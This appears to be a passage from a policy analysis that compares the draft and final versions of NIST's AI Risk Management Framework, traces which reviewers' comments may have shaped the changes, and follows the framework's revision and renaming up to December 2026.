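NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) came out just over three months after the workshop. It has the same four functions, 19 categories and seven characteristics as the second draft, but NIST rewrote most of the sentences. Even small edits could change the meaning, as when NIST deleted "human-defined" from the draft's statement that an AI system generates outputs for "human-defined objectives". The objectives no longer have to come from people.

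### The seven characteristics

NIST moved fairness from third place to last in the list, and changed "fair – and bias is managed" to "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST did not say that the order reflects importance, so the move is not necessarily a demotion. The word "harmful" fits a remark in both versions that bias is not always negative.

In the Core, NIST replaced the evaluation of "computational bias", a term the ACLU and DeepMind had found unclear, with the evaluation of "fairness and bias". The retailer with the hiring software now has a reason to check for recruiters' own bias too. However, NIST also dropped the word "regularly".

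Version 1.0 describes "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and NIST's diagram shows it as the base for the other characteristics. A hiring tool that ranked applicants no better than chance would not meet this condition, even if it protected their privacy. The diagram shows "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. NIST wrote that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, which presupposes transparency.

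NIST also wrote that accountability and transparency concern a system's external setting as well as its internal processes. This is slightly closer to Avanade's view that only people and organisations can be accountable. But NIST deleted the draft's sentence about the responsible party, so the new passage is vaguer about who must answer for a failure. NIST also added that transparency measures should reflect an organisation's resources and its need to protect proprietary information, which gives companies a reason to disclose less.

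DeepMind had complained that the draft made trustworthiness look all-or-nothing. In version 1.0, NIST wrote that trustworthiness "ranges across a spectrum and is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". The second half of that sentence is hard to reconcile with NIST's new discussion of trade-offs, such as the loss of accuracy that privacy-protecting techniques can cause when data are sparse. If trustworthiness depended only on the weakest characteristic, an organisation would have little reason to weigh a large gain in accuracy against a small loss of privacy.

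NIST narrowed the definition of safety by removing the words about causing "physical or psychological harm", leaving only danger to life, health, property or the environment. A chatbot that upsets people without endangering their health would have been unsafe under the draft's definition but might count as safe under the new one. NIST quoted the same international standard in both versions, so it may just have been correcting the quotation.

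NIST kept the term "privacy-enhanced", which Avanade had compared to a marketing slogan. It also kept the pairs of terms that CSET disliked, although its new examples of trade-offs show tensions between different pairs.

### When to stop, and how to measure risk

NIST kept the advice to stop development and deployment, as UC Berkeley's researchers had asked, but changed when it applies. The draft applied it to "some cases where an AI system presents the highest risk", while version 1.0 applies it to "unacceptable negative risk levels". This is a better test, because every organisation has a riskiest system even if all its systems are harmless. But somebody has to decide what is unacceptable, and NIST still does not prescribe a risk tolerance.

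NIST kept the draft's three examples of such risk but put "such as" in front, which makes it clearer that other situations can qualify. It also limited one of them, imminent negative impacts, to "significant" ones. Under version 1.0, work can resume once people have "sufficiently managed" the risks. The draft said "mitigated". MANAGE 1.3 lists accepting a risk as one possible response, so a company could argue that it had managed a risk without reducing it. NIST probably did not intend this, but the draft's wording ruled it out more clearly.

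Avanade had asked for simple guidance on choosing a risk tolerance, but NIST moved slightly further from providing it in version 1.0. In the draft, NIST wrote that the framework "equips organizations to define reasonable risk tolerance" where laws and norms do not set one. In version 1.0, NIST wrote that organisations should define a tolerance themselves and can then use the framework.

NIST added some advice on which systems to prioritize. A system may need higher initial priority if its training data include sensitive personal information or if its outputs affect people. It may need lower priority if it interacts only with other computer systems and was trained on non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. ITI had made a similar contrast between hiring software and weather analysis. NIST's criteria are rough versions of those ITI wanted, but NIST did not give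 developers, deployers and users separate roles in applying them.

New passages also discuss why measurement is difficult. NIST warned that people can game metrics, oversimplify them or overlook differences between the groups affected. It also said organisations need a baseline of human performance to judge a system that replaces or assists people. A hospital cannot tell whether software for reading scans is an improvement unless it knows how many cancers its doctors miss. NIST acknowledged that such comparisons are hard because AI systems often perform tasks differently from humans.

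Version 1.0 also added material on residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has tried to deal with it. NIST wants providers to document this risk so that they consider it fully before deployment and so that users know about it. Under MEASURE 2.6, a system's residual risk must also fall within the organisation's risk tolerance.

### Changes to the Core

NIST added 14 subcategories and lost two, for a total of 72.

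| Function | Second draft | Version 1.0 | Subjects of the new subcategories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | 15 | 19 | Matching effort to risk tolerance; inventories of AI systems; decommissioning; roles in human oversight |
| Map | 18 | 18 | Operator proficiency; processes for human oversight |
| Measure | 18 | 22 | Monitoring in production; transparency and accountability; effectiveness of the tests; problem reports and appeals |
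| Manage | 9 | 13 | Residual risk; previously unknown risks; pre-trained models; communication about incidents |
| Total | 60 | 72 | |

NIST merged two Map subcategories on impacts and dropped MAP 5.3, which confusingly compared "benefits versus impacts", so Map did not grow. NIST also renumbered much of the Core, which can mislead anyone reading the old comments. For example, MEASURE 2.6 was about bias in the draft but is about safety in version 1.0.

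If the retailer adopted the new subcategories, it would also list the ranking software in an inventory (GOVERN 1.6) and plan how to retire it safely (GOVERN 1.7). It would make sure that recruiters could use the software competently (MAP 3.4) and define how they should oversee it (MAP 3.5). It would give applicants a way to report problems and appeal the outcome (MEASURE 3.3).

NIST largely replaced "stakeholders" with "AI actors" or longer descriptions, which sometimes weakened the text. GOVERN 5.1 covered feedback from "external" stakeholders in the draft, but in version 1.0 it covers feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. Those people could be colleagues in another department, so a company could follow the new wording without consulting anyone outside the company.

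MEASURE 1.3 changed in a similar way. The draft had organisations consult affected communities about their assessments. NIST added "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance can more easily justify not consulting them. The ACLU had wanted affected people to be key decision-makers. Affected people gained the appeals process, and MANAGE 4.3 has organisations tell them about incidents and errors, but they gained no power over whether a company deploys a system.

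NIST barely changed its advice on the order of the functions, although Avanade had wanted a recommended order.

### Tracing changes to written comments

Version 1.0 has no list of changes since the draft and no response to individual comments, and NIST does not appear to have published either separately. NIST credited the workshops, written comments and many small meetings together, without linking any of them to a particular change. In August, NIST said its version numbers would help track "key decisions" made during the framework's development, but it deleted that phrase in January.

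The only way to look for a reviewer's influence is therefore to compare the texts. Avanade's comments suit this well because Chris McClean attached them to particular passages.

| Avanade's comment | Second draft | Version 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New markets are not a standard benefit of mapping risks | "beneficial uses of their existing AI systems, and new markets" | "beneficial uses of their existing AI systems" |
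| NIST should specify that it means risk metrics | "metrics or methodologies" | "Risk metrics or methodologies" |
| Security concerns the system as well as its data | "training and output data for AI systems" | "the system and its training and output data" |
| The list of people who design AI leaves out UX/UI (user experience and interface) design | "human factors experts" | "human factors experts (e.g., UX/UI design)" |
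| Priorities come from measuring risk, not from risk tolerance | Advice on priorities is under "Risk Tolerance" | Advice on priorities is under "Risk Prioritization" |

The deletion of "new markets" is weak evidence, since any editor might have cut it. The change to "risk metrics" is stronger evidence because NIST made the clarification Avanade proposed, in the same passage. The addition about design contains another small clue, because it uses Avanade's order, "UX/UI", whereas NIST had written "UI/UX" elsewhere in the draft. Both orders are common, so this could be a coincidence.

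Several matches make it fairly likely that someone at NIST worked through Avanade's notes, but they do not prove that Avanade caused any particular change. Other reviewers may have asked for the same things. Amazon Web Services (2022), for example, also proposed changes to the draft and explained each one. NIST also rewrote so much that some matches would probably have occurred by chance.

Avanade had much less success with its larger objections. NIST kept "accountable" on the list, did not explain how the characteristics relate to particular risks, and added no case studies. It also still began its discussion of measurement with third-party software and data. Avanade had called that order odd in the same note that suggested "risk metrics", so if NIST used the note, it took only the easier suggestion.

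Other reviewers' requests also have close matches:

- NIST replaced "deployed product" with "the AI system to be deployed", which is close to the wording that UC Berkeley's researchers had suggested.
- The same researchers wanted organisations to measure all identified risks. MEASURE 1.1 now covers the risks found under Map, "starting with the most significant". But MANAGE 1.3 still covers responses only to high-priority risks.
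- ITI had asked NIST to state that an unmeasurable risk is not necessarily high. NIST wrote that it is not necessarily high or low, which also prevents companies from treating missing data as reassurance.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted procedures under Govern for withdrawing harmful systems. GOVERN 1.7 covers decommissioning, although it applies to any AI system an organisation retires.

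ITI's sentence is probably the best evidence of influence, since it makes an unusual point and NIST's version is very close to it. The match on decommissioning is less specific, and the ACLU had also wanted organisations to plan how they would shut systems down, so at least two groups could have influenced that text.

Some additions are harder to connect to a request. NIST added the risk of infringing intellectual property to GOVERN 6.1 and MAP 4.1, and it also added a reminder that copyright may cover training data, but it did not explain either addition.

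### Matches with the workshop's topics

Version 1.0 added a paragraph on cross-sectoral profiles, the change that most closely matches a workshop session. These profiles cover models or activities common to many sectors, and NIST gave large language models as an example. The idea resembles the general-purpose AI profile that Barrett and colleagues had proposed in the reading for the profiles panel.

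NIST knew about the proposal before the panel, because it had put the paper on the reading list. The panel discussion may have persuaded NIST to include cross-sectoral profiles, or NIST may already have decided to include them. Without a record of the discussion, there is no way to tell.

Version 1.0 newly warns that people may come to rely on measurements "in unexpected ways". The warning fits the panel on measurement, whose suggested reading included *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*. But the same passage also acknowledges the lack of consensus on measurement methods, and ITI had asked for that acknowledgement in writing before the workshop. The passage could have come from the panel, the reading, ITI's comments or NIST's own staff.

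Human oversight is an even weaker match between the workshop and version 1.0, because the draft already had a passage on it. NIST developed that passage into new subcategories and an appendix on how people interact with AI. The Map panel's readings supported involving affected people, but NIST made consultation under MEASURE 1.3 more conditional in the final version.

### From 2023 to December 2026

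Jones Day's *U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists the companion materials NIST released with version 1.0: the Playbook, a roadmap for further work, a crosswalk, an explanatory video and a set of "Perspectives". In the draft, NIST wrote that the Playbook "will" describe practices for measuring and managing risk. NIST changed this to the present tense in version 1.0, which suggests that the missing parts were ready or nearly ready. NIST said it would review comments on the Playbook twice a year.

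Version 1.0 omits the draft's crosswalk to other AI policies. A separate crosswalk is easier to update, which was useful while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024, 18 months after the framework, according to a timeline by Schlenoff. Generative AI was an obvious subject for the cross-sectoral profiles that NIST had added to version 1.0, because it produces text, images and other content for many industries. In April 2026, NIST issued a concept note, an early outline, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

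On July 23, 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that directed NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change from the framework, according to *White House unveils AI Action Plan* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The instruction on diversity affects the Core most directly. GOVERN 3 is about "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and MAP 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. GOVERN 3 also contains the new subcategory on roles in human oversight, so NIST would have to move that subcategory if it deleted the category.

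It is less clear what NIST would remove on the other two subjects, because the main text of version 1.0 does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". The passages closest to climate change, including MEASURE 2.12, are about energy use and environmental impact. NIST could keep them or treat them as references to climate change.

In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the Action Plan. By August, NIST had posted a notice on the framework's website that a revised version was in progress. It had apparently not published one by December 6, 2026. NIST had separately planned a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, and it is not clear whether the current revision will include such a review.

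A revised framework may also have a different name. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explained that existing legal definitions did not change for the time being. By the next day, NIST had renamed its main page on the subject *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework".

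On November 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", so it has started using the new term in technical guidance. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some other agencies still using "AI" in December.
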